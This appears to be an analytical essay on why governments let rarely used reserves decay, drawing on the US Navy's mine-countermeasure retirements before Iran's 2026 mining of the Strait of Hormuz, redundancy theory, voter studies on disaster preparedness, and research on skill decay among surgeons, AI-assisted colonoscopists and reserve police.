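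The Navy retired its last four Avengers in the Gulf in September 2025. The other four still in service were in Japan. The following March, reports appeared that Iran was mining the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. According to FPRI, the four retired ships had arrived in Philadelphia for scrapping the day before those reports.

The new ships were not in position either. Three had reached the Middle East during 2025, but by March two of them were in Southeast Asia. FPRI reported that the third was still in the Gulf, while NPR reported that it was in Asia too. A ship that can do several jobs is easier to justify in a budget, but commanders are also more likely to send it elsewhere. The old minesweepers were slow and had only one job, so they tended to stay where the Navy expected mines.

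Britain had also withdrawn the crewed minehunters it had long kept in Bahrain, some of a type dating from the 1980s, and was moving to unmanned equipment. By June 2026 it was sending equipment back to the region. The Royal Navy had put a new underwater mine disposal system on a support ship, the *Lyme Bay*, while Britain and France planned a multinational clearance, according to Schuler (2026) in *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape*.

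### The navies' case for retiring the ships

The case for retiring the four Gulf minesweepers is stronger than the timing suggests. Each had served for more than 30 years. The first littoral combat ship with the replacement equipment reached the Middle East in May 2025, four months before the old ships retired. A Navy official told Military Times that the new equipment could find and destroy mines from a safer distance. After Iran began laying mines, the Navy said it still had no plans to bring any of the old ships back.

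Safety is a serious argument for replacing the Avengers with robots. An Avenger working in the strait in spring 2026 would have moved slowly through a minefield within range of Iranian missiles and drones, where a robot can be lost without anyone dying. The old ships were also not especially fast at finding mines. Sam Howard, a retired captain who once commanded a coastal minehunter, told Military Times that the Navy preferred to search with helicopters, which cover more water in less time and put fewer ships at risk.

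The Navy also did not need the ships on the first day of the war. Ideally, navies wait until the fighting stops before they clear mines. James Foggo, a retired admiral, told NPR that any attempt to reopen the strait would take a month to start, because it would need air patrols and destroyers to escort the tankers. The Navy could have used part of that month to move ships from elsewhere.

The Pentagon's testing office reported in March 2026 that the Navy had done no operational tests of the new equipment on the new ships in the previous financial year, and that there was too little data to judge whether it worked. The Navy had therefore retired the old ships in the Gulf without good evidence that the new ones could do the job there. It could have kept two or more of the old ships in Bahrain until it had that evidence, but it would have had to pay for crews and for repairs to very old hulls.

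### Clearing the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Accounts differ on when the mining began. The United States was striking Iranian minelaying boats in March. *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says* (Slayton, 2026) dates the mining of the main shipping routes to early April. Two US destroyers entered the strait on 11 April to start the clearance. The military said underwater drones would join them, then said little for more than four months.

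In late August Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, announced that American forces had cleared the recognized shipping lanes of mines. He credited Navy divers, SEALs (the Navy's special forces) and aircraft from four services (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*). But the centre that advises merchant ships in the region warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the lanes and said that surveying and clearance were continuing.

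According to *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026), which draws on *Financial Times* reporting, robotic boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar, mostly at night. When they found a likely mine, divers could approach it from an inflatable boat, attach an explosive charge and set it off. Underwater robots could also destroy mines. It is unclear how much of this equipment belonged to the littoral combat ships' package, so the operation is better evidence about unmanned mine clearance in general than about that package.

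The results look good at first sight. No American casualties were reported, and by early September maritime authorities had not confirmed any mine strikes on ships. Shipping executives and security advisers were confident that the southern part of the strait, near Oman, was clear. Pavithran's *US commander reveals what he saw — and did not see — in Hormuz* (2026) reported at the end of October that the American military still described the lanes as open.

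Nobody outside the military knows how many mines the equipment found or missed. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, said in June that there were about 80 in the main lanes. If that figure is right and US forces removed them all, they cleared about four a week. But the only confirmed sighting was by a Pakistani survey ship in May, and analysts found no clear evidence in satellite images for some of Iran's claims. An absence of explosions could mean the search worked well or there were few mines to find. Iran also claimed at the end of August that a supertanker had hit two mines.

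Clearing mines did not restore normal shipping. About 138 ships a day passed through the strait in 2025. Over two days in late August 2026, US forces helped 37 through, and few others were crossing. Insurance for a voyage could cost ten times what it had before the war. Iran was still firing on ships, and it could lay more mines. On 30 August US forces struck rocket launchers on an Iranian island, saying the launchers were about to fire mines into the strait. A larger fleet of minesweepers would not have removed these dangers.

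The Navy evidently wanted more unmanned equipment afterward. In November The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify* reported an order for 82 small underwater vehicles that can search for mines, in addition to the 50 the Navy already had. The manufacturer called them operationally proven, but it has an interest in the claim. Iranian media said in September that Iran had captured two American underwater drones of other types.

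The war showed that the Navy still relied on people, but it did not prove the critics right about unmanned equipment. Divers, an even older method than minesweepers, were still available in 2026 after the Gulf minesweepers had gone. Navy divers and SEALs have other work in peacetime, such as salvage and raids, which probably helped keep them funded and in practice.

### Budget pressure, age or confidence

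Budget pressure only weakly explains the closure of Loran-C. The yearly saving was tiny by federal standards, and the government had paid the same amount for years. A search for savings in 2009 helps explain the timing, but the administration chose Loran-C because it was confident in GPS. The network's age also explains less than officials implied. It dated from 1957, but engineers had modernized all 18 transmitters in the continental United States by 2005. The buildings and runways in Alaska were in worse condition.

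Age is an even weaker explanation for the retirement of the coastal minehunters, which were among the youngest ships of their kind. The Navy retired them because it wanted to save their running costs and trusted a replacement that had not yet entered service. Of all these retirements, this one best fits the idea that unused capacity is cut first. The new equipment was not ready for some 16 years. The closure of the Mine Warfare Command in the same period is harder to classify, but it removed the officers best placed to object, whether or not anyone intended that.

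Age is the best immediate explanation for the retirement of the Gulf minesweepers and their British counterparts. The American ships were worn out, and their replacements had arrived, though the Navy had not tested them properly. A shortage of money in 2025 probably played little part. But the Navy had had three decades to order new crewed minesweepers and had put its money into the littoral combat ship instead. By the time the old ships wore out, keeping a crewed force in the Gulf would have meant building a new one.

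## Incentive theory and voter studies on why unused capacity is cut

The US Navy retired its coastal minehunters by 2007, and few of the officials responsible can still have been in their posts when Iran mined the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. The usual explanation for cuts to idle capacity starts with such delays. A reserve costs money every year but is useful only in a rare event, so the harm from cutting it comes late, often after the people who made the cut have left. Few people organize to defend it, because nearly everyone benefits only a little.

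### A rare event and a short term in office

If an emergency has a 2 percent chance of happening in any year, an official who serves one four-year term has about an 8 percent chance of facing it (1 − 0.98⁴). Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such emergency is about 45 percent.

Suppose that a reserve against this emergency costs $100 million a year and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the emergency happened. On average, the reserve prevents $200 million of damage a year, twice its cost, so the country should keep it.

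A short term in office does not by itself give an official a reason to cut the reserve, because both the risk and the cost shrink in the same proportion when the period is four years instead of thirty. An official who cared fully about damage before the next election and ignored everything after it would still keep the reserve.

The answer changes when a cut takes time to weaken the reserve, because trained people and stored parts remain useful for a while after the money stops. If the reserve would keep working for three years after the cut, the official leaves the country unprotected only in the fourth year.

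| Effect of the cut | Country, over 30 years | Official's term, if harm starts at once | Official's term, if harm starts after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money saved | $3 billion | $400 million | $400 million |
| Average extra damage | $6 billion | $800 million | $200 million |
| Chance of an emergency while unprotected | 45% | 8% | 2% |

In the last column, the cut saves twice as much as it costs from the official's point of view, although the country loses more than it saves. The same delay discourages the next official from reversing the cut. If the reserve takes three years to rebuild, a successor would pay $400 million over a term for one year of protection. Such a delay is realistic, since aircraft parts and missiles take roughly two to four years to arrive.

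Officials also risk losing no more than their careers, even though the emergency would cost the country $10 billion. If voters would punish a $1 billion failure just as harshly, officials have too little reason to insure against the larger one. They can instead spend the $100 million a year on a road or a clinic, whose users will notice it.

Even a reserve worth twice its cost has a 55 percent chance of going unused for 30 years. If it does, critics can correctly say that nobody needed it in three decades.

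The people whom a reserve would save decades from now cannot lobby for it, because they do not know they will need it. Loran-C had many potential users, but no group needed it enough to pay for it. By contrast, a company that hopes to win a contract with the freed money knows exactly what it stands to gain.

### Landau's defence of duplication

Officials may also cut a backup because duplication looks like bad management. Political scientist Martin Landau attacked that view in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He began with a pilot who landed an airliner safely despite a faulty rudder by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau observed that airliners are reliable because they contain so much duplication.

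He drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that engineers can build a reliable machine from unreliable parts if they include enough spares. Suppose a device fails one time in ten. If spares can take over and each fails independently at the same rate, two devices will both fail one time in a hundred, and three will all fail one time in a thousand. Each spare adds the same cost and cuts the risk of total failure by a factor of ten.

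Backups help most when a process has many steps that must all work. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on a blog about Pentagon purchasing, gives the example of a process with 100 steps that each work 99 percent of the time. The whole process succeeds only 37 percent of the time. If every step had an independent backup of the same quality, it would succeed 99 percent of the time, for about twice the cost. Achieving the same reliability by improving each step instead would usually cost much more.

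Landau also thought that duplication helps people discover mistakes. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argued that an organization cut down to the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors because it would have nothing to compare its results with. The blog's example is rocket launches. The Pentagon was paying more than $400 million per launch on average until SpaceX showed that a launch could cost under $100 million. Similarly, a navigator who has a sextant as a backup to GPS can notice that the GPS receiver is badly wrong, which they might otherwise miss.

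### Sagan's warning about extra guards

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, questioned the value of such duplication in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear sites, partly because leaders need to be seen to act after a disaster. Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

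Extra parts can cause the whole system to fail. Adding engines to an aircraft makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, a larger guard force is more likely to include a traitor. If each guard has a 1 percent chance of working for the attackers, the chance of at least one traitor is 5 percent in a force of five and 18 percent in a force of 20. Backups can also share a weakness that nobody has noticed. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner broke apart and the aircraft lost all three of its hydraulic systems, which experts had considered impossible (Downer, 2009, *When Failure is an Option*).

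People also tend to do less when they expect someone else to do the job, which Sagan called social shirking. Guards who know that automated sentries watch the same fence would have a reason to watch it less carefully. People who feel well protected may also take more risks. For example, a captain with three navigation systems might sail closer to the rocks.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted the warning but showed how much it depends on assumptions. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried milder versions in which each added guard lowers effectiveness by 15 percent or 5 percent of its remaining value. The table gives the resulting chance that at least one guard stops the attack.

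| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15 percent each time | Lose 5 percent each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards can be useless or nearly perfect, depending on the assumption used. Nobody had published data showing which assumption is closer to the truth, but Bunn doubted the harshest one because many sites around the world employ large guard forces. He suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage.

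Adding guards can also make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a serious attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stay and fight. It can also better withstand a traitor, since losing one of 20 defenders matters much less than losing one of five. Bunn's evidence from the months after September 2001 suggests that haste was the greater problem. Plants that needed guards quickly overworked their existing ones, checked and trained recruits less, and held down pay. A government that lets a reserve decay and then rebuilds it in a hurry can expect similar problems.

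Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three warnings in a computer simulation of a growing guard force. Security improved at first, then declined as infiltrators got in, and shirking made the problem worse. Overconfidence did no harm by itself but left the force more exposed to infiltrators. These results are weak evidence about real guards, because Ghaffarzadegan kept supervisory capacity fixed while the number of guards grew, which almost guaranteed more infiltration.

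Sagan's argument is a good reason to make backups different from the main system and to test them, but not to go without them. Shirking also helps explain the cuts themselves, because organizations, like guards, can shirk when they rely on each other. The United States, for example, neglected its minesweepers partly because it could count on European ones.

### What voters reward

If voters rewarded officials for preparing, much of the incentive problem would disappear. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for such a reward in US disaster spending, using results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. They sorted federal spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then checked whether the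 president's party did better in a county after it had received more of either, allowing for the county's usual voting and the national swing.

When a county received $10 per person in relief spending instead of $1, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero.

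Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness reduced disaster damage by about $7 over the next election cycle and by about $15 in total. The margin of error on the $7 is wide, from less than $2 to about $13, but even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. The government may have paid for the most urgent projects first, in which case another dollar would have achieved less. Between 1985 and 2004, it spent only $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

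Healy and Malhotra tested why this happened, and their results do not entirely support the simple incentive theory. If voters forgot quickly, relief in the last year before an election should have won more votes than earlier relief, but it did not. If voters were confused about which president deserved credit, they should have rewarded projects that began and ended within one term, but they did not. Larger projects also won no more votes than small ones.

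Disaster relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals. Relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than flood defences did. Almost all preparedness money also went to shared needs, so voters may have been rewarding personal payments rather than objecting to preparation.

These patterns come from past elections, not an experiment. Presidents sent more relief to counties that already supported them. Healy and Malhotra controlled for each county's previous vote, but some of the link between relief and votes may still reflect where presidents chose to send money.

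A disaster can make preparation popular, but attention then fades. In 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 percent of California's voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood defences, although most of them lived nowhere near the levees the money was for. Late in 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2 percent named flood protection as their top concern, though the change in the question exaggerates the fall. The government had started improving the city's levees in response to a hurricane in 1965. It planned to finish by 1978, postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, and was still working on them when Katrina struck.

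### What voters say they want

People express much more support for preparation when surveyed. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparation, a far larger share than the government does.

Living through a disaster did not seem to change people's minds. Bechtel and Mannino found no clear link between people's answers and either their reported experience or records of damage and injuries where they lived. If this holds for other emergencies, a government cannot count on voters to value a reserve more after a crisis.

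Information increased support for preparation, but only modestly given the savings described. The researchers told some respondents that, according to experts, more preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. These respondents allocated about $5 million more to preparation than those given no information, who allocated $44 million on average. When asked about a $2 million dam that would save $20 million in a flood that came once every ten years, over 30 percent of people opposed it or were indifferent.

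Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. Asked in 2021 which kind of spending should have priority, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. People still preferred prevention after reading a list of arguments for relief, and the preference was still strong in 2023, when fewer people were thinking about Covid.

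The same researchers asked people how likely they would be to re-elect an imaginary governor. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and others had declined to. Spending more on prevention helped a governor about three times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with prevention spending and by 1.5 points with relief spending.

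People may give high-minded survey answers that they would not act on, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 state referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which legislators had asked voters to approve measures purely for disaster preparation. Voters approved nine of them (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of all state referendums that legislators put to voters in a similar period. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because there were few referendums and legislators sometimes called the vote soon after a disaster.

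The survey's wording may also have increased support for prevention. It described prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which implies that the spending works. Few people would choose to clean up after a flood they could have avoided. The benefit of a military reserve is less certain, since the reserve may never be needed and may fail when it is.

### Why both findings can be true

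Voters can favour prevention and still not reward it, because they may not know what a president spent on flood control. Everyone in the survey learned what the governor had done. But the government's actual spending on preparedness before elections was so low, usually between $1 and $2 per person over three years, that few voters can have noticed it, whereas people do notice when a relief payment arrives. Healy and Malhotra found that bigger projects won no extra votes, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but voters can be unaware of even a big project, and the study had no measure of news coverage.

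Politicians may also misjudge voters. For *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022), Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed the public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. But according to the 2035 Initiative's summary of the research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the legislators were more willing to spend on relief. If legislators believe that preparedness wins no votes, they will not advertise it, and voters will not hear about it.

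How strongly people hold a view also matters. A person who prefers prevention when a survey raises the subject may choose a president on the economy, abortion or party loyalty. Respondents judging the imaginary governor did not have to weigh such concerns, because they were told only whether they had voted for the governor before and what the governor had done about disasters.

The results of one programme suggest that publicity can help. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency gave grants of $500,000 or $1 million to 57 communities, which planned their own preparations with local businesses and leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in the vote for the president's party was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in these communities' counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the chosen counties may have differed in other ways. The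 next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was credited with reducing the damage from that earthquake.

Together, the studies give little support to the idea that voters dislike preparation. *Prevention or relief?* (2026), a more recent experiment, also found no general preference for relief. The findings are consistent with a weaker version of the incentive theory, in which voters do not object to a reserve but will not notice if it is cut.

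### How far disasters resemble wars

None of these studies covered missiles or reserve brigades, so they apply to defence only by analogy. The analogy is close in some respects, because both kinds of preparation cost money now to reduce harm from an event that may never come, and both mainly protect everyone at once.

In other respects, defence should be worse off than disaster prevention. In 95 percent of Healy and Malhotra's observations, a county had suffered at least one natural event causing $50,000 of damage in the previous three years. Voters therefore have frequent chances to see whether flood defences work, while a country may go decades without a major war. Governments also keep missile stocks and much readiness data secret. Short said in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* that officials need not fear a backlash if a project is not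 wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of why it is needed. A general explaining why a reserve is needed might have to reveal a weakness to an enemy.

Much of the defence budget, however, reaches identifiable people as wages and contracts, which makes it more like the relief payments that won votes than the flood control that did not. This political advantage is uneven, because a base or a shipyard employs thousands of people in one place, while cancelling an exercise eliminates hardly any jobs. The analogy with disaster spending therefore fits training and stored parts better than it fits whole units or ships.

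Voters also have less direct influence over military cuts than over disaster spending. A president proposes disaster spending and later faces the electorate, but officers and civil servants, whom voters cannot remove, propose many of the cuts to training and ammunition. These officials may stay in a post for only two or three years, which makes the problem of delay more severe, but they may also care about their service's reputation long after they leave.

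### When cutting is right

Cutting a reserve is sometimes the right decision. The imaginary reserve breaks even if the emergency has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. If the threat recedes and the chance falls to half a percent, the reserve prevents an average of $50 million of damage a year but still costs $100 million. Keeping it would waste money that could protect people from something else. The US Army made this kind of judgement when it reduced its ammunition requirement after the Soviet Union collapsed.

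Landau's arithmetic also shows when to stop adding backups. Suppose a failure would cost $1 billion and the main system has a 10 percent chance of failing in a year. A backup of equal quality reduces the average yearly loss from $100 million to $10 million, saving $90 million. A second reduces it to $1 million, saving $9 million, and a third saves less than $1 million. If each backup costs $5 million a year, the government should pay for two. Landau accepted that the cost of making a system completely safe may be prohibitive.

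Coastal guns are a good example of a reserve that the United States gave up and has not needed since, because no enemy fleet has attacked an American harbour. For generations the Army kept heavy guns in forts around harbours such as New York and San Francisco to sink enemy warships. In 1942 a Japanese submarine shelled one of these forts, in Oregon, and the fort's commander chose not to fire back. After the war the Army scrapped the guns, and in 1950 it abolished the Coast Artillery as a separate branch.

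The absence of an attack since 1950 does not prove that the decision was right. Even if the chance of an attack had been 2 percent a year, there would have been about a one in five chance of none by 2026. What officials could see at the time is better evidence. The United States had the strongest navy in the world, and aircraft could sink a ship long before it came within range of the forts, so other forces that the country was already paying for could do the guns' job. When the government closed Loran-C, it could not claim that a system it was already paying for could replace it.

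The services can also keep idle capacity for too long, as they did with surplus ammunition in the 1990s because storage cost them nothing. The incentive theory can explain both this and the opposite mistake, because both depend on who pays and who gets the credit. It therefore predicts cuts where the official who makes the decision gets to use the savings, rather than a general bias towards cutting.

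### Weapons that nobody fires

The theory that lack of use leads to cuts does not easily explain spending on nuclear missiles. The United States has never fired one in war, yet it has paid for them for more than sixty years. The Acquisition Talk post blamed the Pentagon's budgeting system, introduced in the 1960s under Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, for eliminating useful duplication. A reader commented that under the same system the country paid for three overlapping ways to deliver nuclear weapons, because analysts judged that the Soviet threat justified them. This suggests that officials can defend an expensive backup when they take the danger seriously enough.

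Healy and Malhotra discuss a civilian exception. After September 2001 the government spent heavily on preventing further attacks on airliners, although such attacks are very rare. They attribute this to the visibility of airport security, and suspect that the spending was excessive. So a reserve against a rare danger can keep its funding if people remember the danger and can see the protection.

Supporters of the incentive theory can adjust it by saying that a reserve keeps its funding if the public sees it, if it supports many jobs, or if cutting it would do immediate harm. Each condition is reasonable, but if supporters add them after seeing which weapons kept their funding, the theory can explain any outcome.

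Comparing the Tomahawk with the JASSM is a harder test, because the United States bought far more JASSMs despite having used them less. Lack of use cannot explain that difference, and neither can visibility or jobs, since both missiles are out of public view and made by large companies. Voters had little to do with either choice. More likely, the Air Force ranked its missile highly, while the Navy cut munitions to pay for other programs.

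## Skill-retention studies of people who seldom practise

Skills fade much sooner than stored missiles expire, and they can fade even without budget cuts. A reserve unit that is fully staffed and paid can still lose the ability to do its job because its members never practise it.

### How fast skills fade

Psychologists have studied how people lose skills since the early 1900s. Much of the work outside laboratories has used military tasks, because armed forces train so many people for things they rarely do. The best-known review, by Arthur and colleagues (1998), combined 189 results from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) re-examines that review and adds a much larger one.

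Reviewers express skill loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread, so that they can compare tasks as different as typing and tank gunnery. Someone who finishes a course with an average score and then loses one standard deviation performs worse than 84 percent of the class did on the last day.

Arthur and colleagues found almost no loss of skill within a day of training and a loss of 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. The longer-term figure comes from only three results, covering 275 people, and half of the results overall involved gaps of a week or less. Losses also didn't grow steadily, averaging about 1.0 standard deviation after one to seven days but only 0.65 after one to three months. People don't regain skills by waiting, so the short and long studies must have tested different things. Tatel suspects that tasks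 such as memorizing nonsense syllables inflated the early losses. When he repeated the analysis using only physical skills and studies from the same period, accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations in the first week and by 2.5 after more than a year.

In 2010 Wang reviewed 35 studies of workplace training in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*. Wang found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and how long people had gone without practice. None of the studies covered a gap longer than six months, so they are of little help in judging a reserve that might go unused for years.

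Tatel's own review covered 457 reports on physical skills. The published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), gives these average rates:

| What the test measured | Loss per month without regular use, in standard deviations | Time until half the gains from training are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.08 | 6.5 months |
| Speed | 0.06 | 13 months |
| Both together | 0.06 | 11 months |

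These are the best estimates available, but they are weakest for the long gaps that matter most to a reserve. Only 14 of the 493 gaps between training and testing in the main analysis were longer than a year.

Tatel thinks the true losses may be larger. More than a quarter of his results showed people improving while they were supposedly not practising, and 122 of those came after gaps of more than a week. Some people had probably practised without the researchers reporting it. Others relearned the task during the test, and their poor first attempts were hidden because many studies reported an average over several attempts.

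### Which skills fade, and how quickly they return

Arthur and colleagues found that accuracy declined about three times as much as speed. Tatel warns against drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons, because people can trade speed for accuracy or accuracy for speed. A worker who is out of practice and slows down to avoid mistakes will seem to have lost only speed.

People retained skills better on complex tasks than on simple ones, and better on tasks from real jobs than on laboratory exercises. Tasks from real jobs also tend to be more complex, so it is unclear whether the complexity or the real-world setting matters. Tatel sorted the real tasks into military, medical, sporting and other groups, but found no notable differences between them. A planner therefore cannot use these findings to estimate how soon a police officer's marksmanship will fade compared with their first aid.

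Retraining is usually quicker than learning the first time. An early experimenter, Swift, practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Another, Hill, tried typing again after 25 years and then after 50, when he was over 80. In these early studies, people rarely matched their old performance at the first attempt, but they regained it faster than they had first reached it.

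Tatel compares returning to a long-unused skill to riding a bicycle after years away, when the rider wobbles at first but is soon fine. The wobble is harmless on a quiet road, but a patient whose heart has stopped may die during the rescuer's first clumsy minute. Tatel also cites a study of tank crews by Henik and colleagues (1999), which found that simple refresher exercises often failed to restore skills such as operating the gunner's position.

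Occasional practice helped people keep their accuracy. Tests seemed to count as practice, since people who had already been tested once during the gap lost accuracy more slowly afterwards. Tatel found no such benefit for speed, though few studies had checked for one.

### Military surgeons between wars

Military surgeons can remain in service, and even stay busy, while losing the skills they need in war, because in peacetime they mostly treat ordinary illnesses. Senator Roger Wicker described this loss in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Stabilizing the Military Health System to Prepare for Large-Scale Combat Operations*, the record of a March 2025 hearing. The loss of wartime medical skills between wars is common and is known as the "peacetime effect".

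One witness, the retired Air Force trauma surgeon Jeremy Cannon, told the senators that fewer than 10 percent of military general surgeons now treat enough patients, with severe enough injuries, to be ready for combat (*Statement by Colonel (Dr.) Jeremy W. Cannon, USAFR (Ret.)*, 2025). He cited a study led by Michael Dalton of Harvard Medical School, which found that 16.7 percent of general surgeons met the military's standard in 2015 and 10.1 percent did in 2019 (*Military Surgeons Are Losing Medical Skills, Study Says*, 2021). Cannon's figure was therefore about six years old when he gave it, and slightly lower than the study's.

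The standard is a score for how relevant a surgeon's recent operations are to treating the wounded. Holt, Hueman and colleagues developed it for general and orthopaedic surgeons and tried it out in six military hospitals and clinics (*Clinical Readiness Program*). It measures practice, so a surgeon who falls short might still operate well on a soldier with a chest wound. Dalton's team counted operations in military hospitals, so they may have missed work that some surgeons do off duty in civilian ones. These gaps make the 10 percent figure a poor estimate of how many surgeons could cope with a war, but they matter less for the downward trend because the team used the same standard in both years.

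Surgeons got less practice mainly because understaffed military hospitals sent patients to private ones, which cost more. The remaining military doctors had fewer cases, and their skills declined. Wicker told the hearing that the services had cut medical staff sharply in 2019, assuming that military hospitals could easily hire civilians to replace them. The hospitals could not, and Congress stopped further cuts in 2020. The budget for military hospitals has also fallen by nearly 12 percent since 2015.

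Holt and colleagues found that orthopaedic surgeons were more likely than general surgeons to meet the standard. This may be because soldiers break bones in peacetime too, but few suffer gunshot wounds.

Cannon told the senators that one in four battlefield deaths is potentially survivable, but he did not estimate how many of those deaths better-practised surgeons would prevent. He wants the military to concentrate its trauma patients in five or six of its own hospitals and to place more of its teams in busy civilian trauma centres. He has a stake in the idea because he leads such a partnership with a Navy team in Philadelphia, but it is still sensible, since a civilian with a gunshot wound needs much the same surgery as a soldier.

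### Pilots and doctors who work with automation

Automation can also take practice away from people who do the same job every day, such as airline pilots, because the autopilot does most of the flying. Fortune (2025) mentions earlier evidence of people in aviation relying too much on automation, at the expense of safety. But overreliance is different from losing a skill. A pilot who trusts a faulty autopilot for too long may still fly well by hand after taking over. More practice at flying by hand might do little for that pilot, though it would help one who has lost the skill.

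The same distinction matters for the best-known study of doctors who work with AI, which Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published in 2025. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark anything suspicious in the video. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it for only some patients. The researchers compared the colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the software arrived and in the three months after.

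Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews results from 19 doctors before and after they began using AI software. The doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They found about as many advanced adenomas as before.

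The doctors may simply have been busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The patients differed too, but one difference strengthens the result, because the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and the detection rate should therefore have gone up.

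Studies published since then have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI and 27.2 percent after losing it, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more while they had AI. After losing it, they did about as well as they had at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. Some of them did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, and they were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

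Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline was temporary, because it appeared while the doctors were still using AI for their other patients. A Japanese study makes this less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) describes a hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Doctors there kept working both with and without it, and their detection rate without it did not fall over three years. The study covered a single hospital and did not assign patients at random.

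The evidence that AI erodes this skill is weak. The Polish result is a reason to keep checking, but it is the exception among these studies, and a change of habit or a heavier workload could explain it. All of these doctors also kept doing colonoscopies themselves, with or without software. A reserve police officer whose job machines have taken over entirely would lose far more practice, and is closer to the surgeon whose patients have gone to another hospital.

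### Soldiers and police held in reserve

The decay rates apply most directly to physical tasks that one person does alone, such as shooting, handcuffing or stopping bleeding. Tatel estimates that people lose one standard deviation of accuracy after nine to twelve months without regular practice. If 84 percent of a police reserve passed a shooting test at the end of training and everyone then lost that much accuracy, only half would still pass.

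The first members of such a reserve would probably do better than these studies suggest. Most of the studies tested people who had only recently learned the task, whereas an officer with 15 years on the street has used some of these skills thousands of times. But if machines take over the street work, later recruits won't get that experience. The reserve could perform well in its first decade, while its veterans remain, and lead officials to overestimate how well it will perform in its second.

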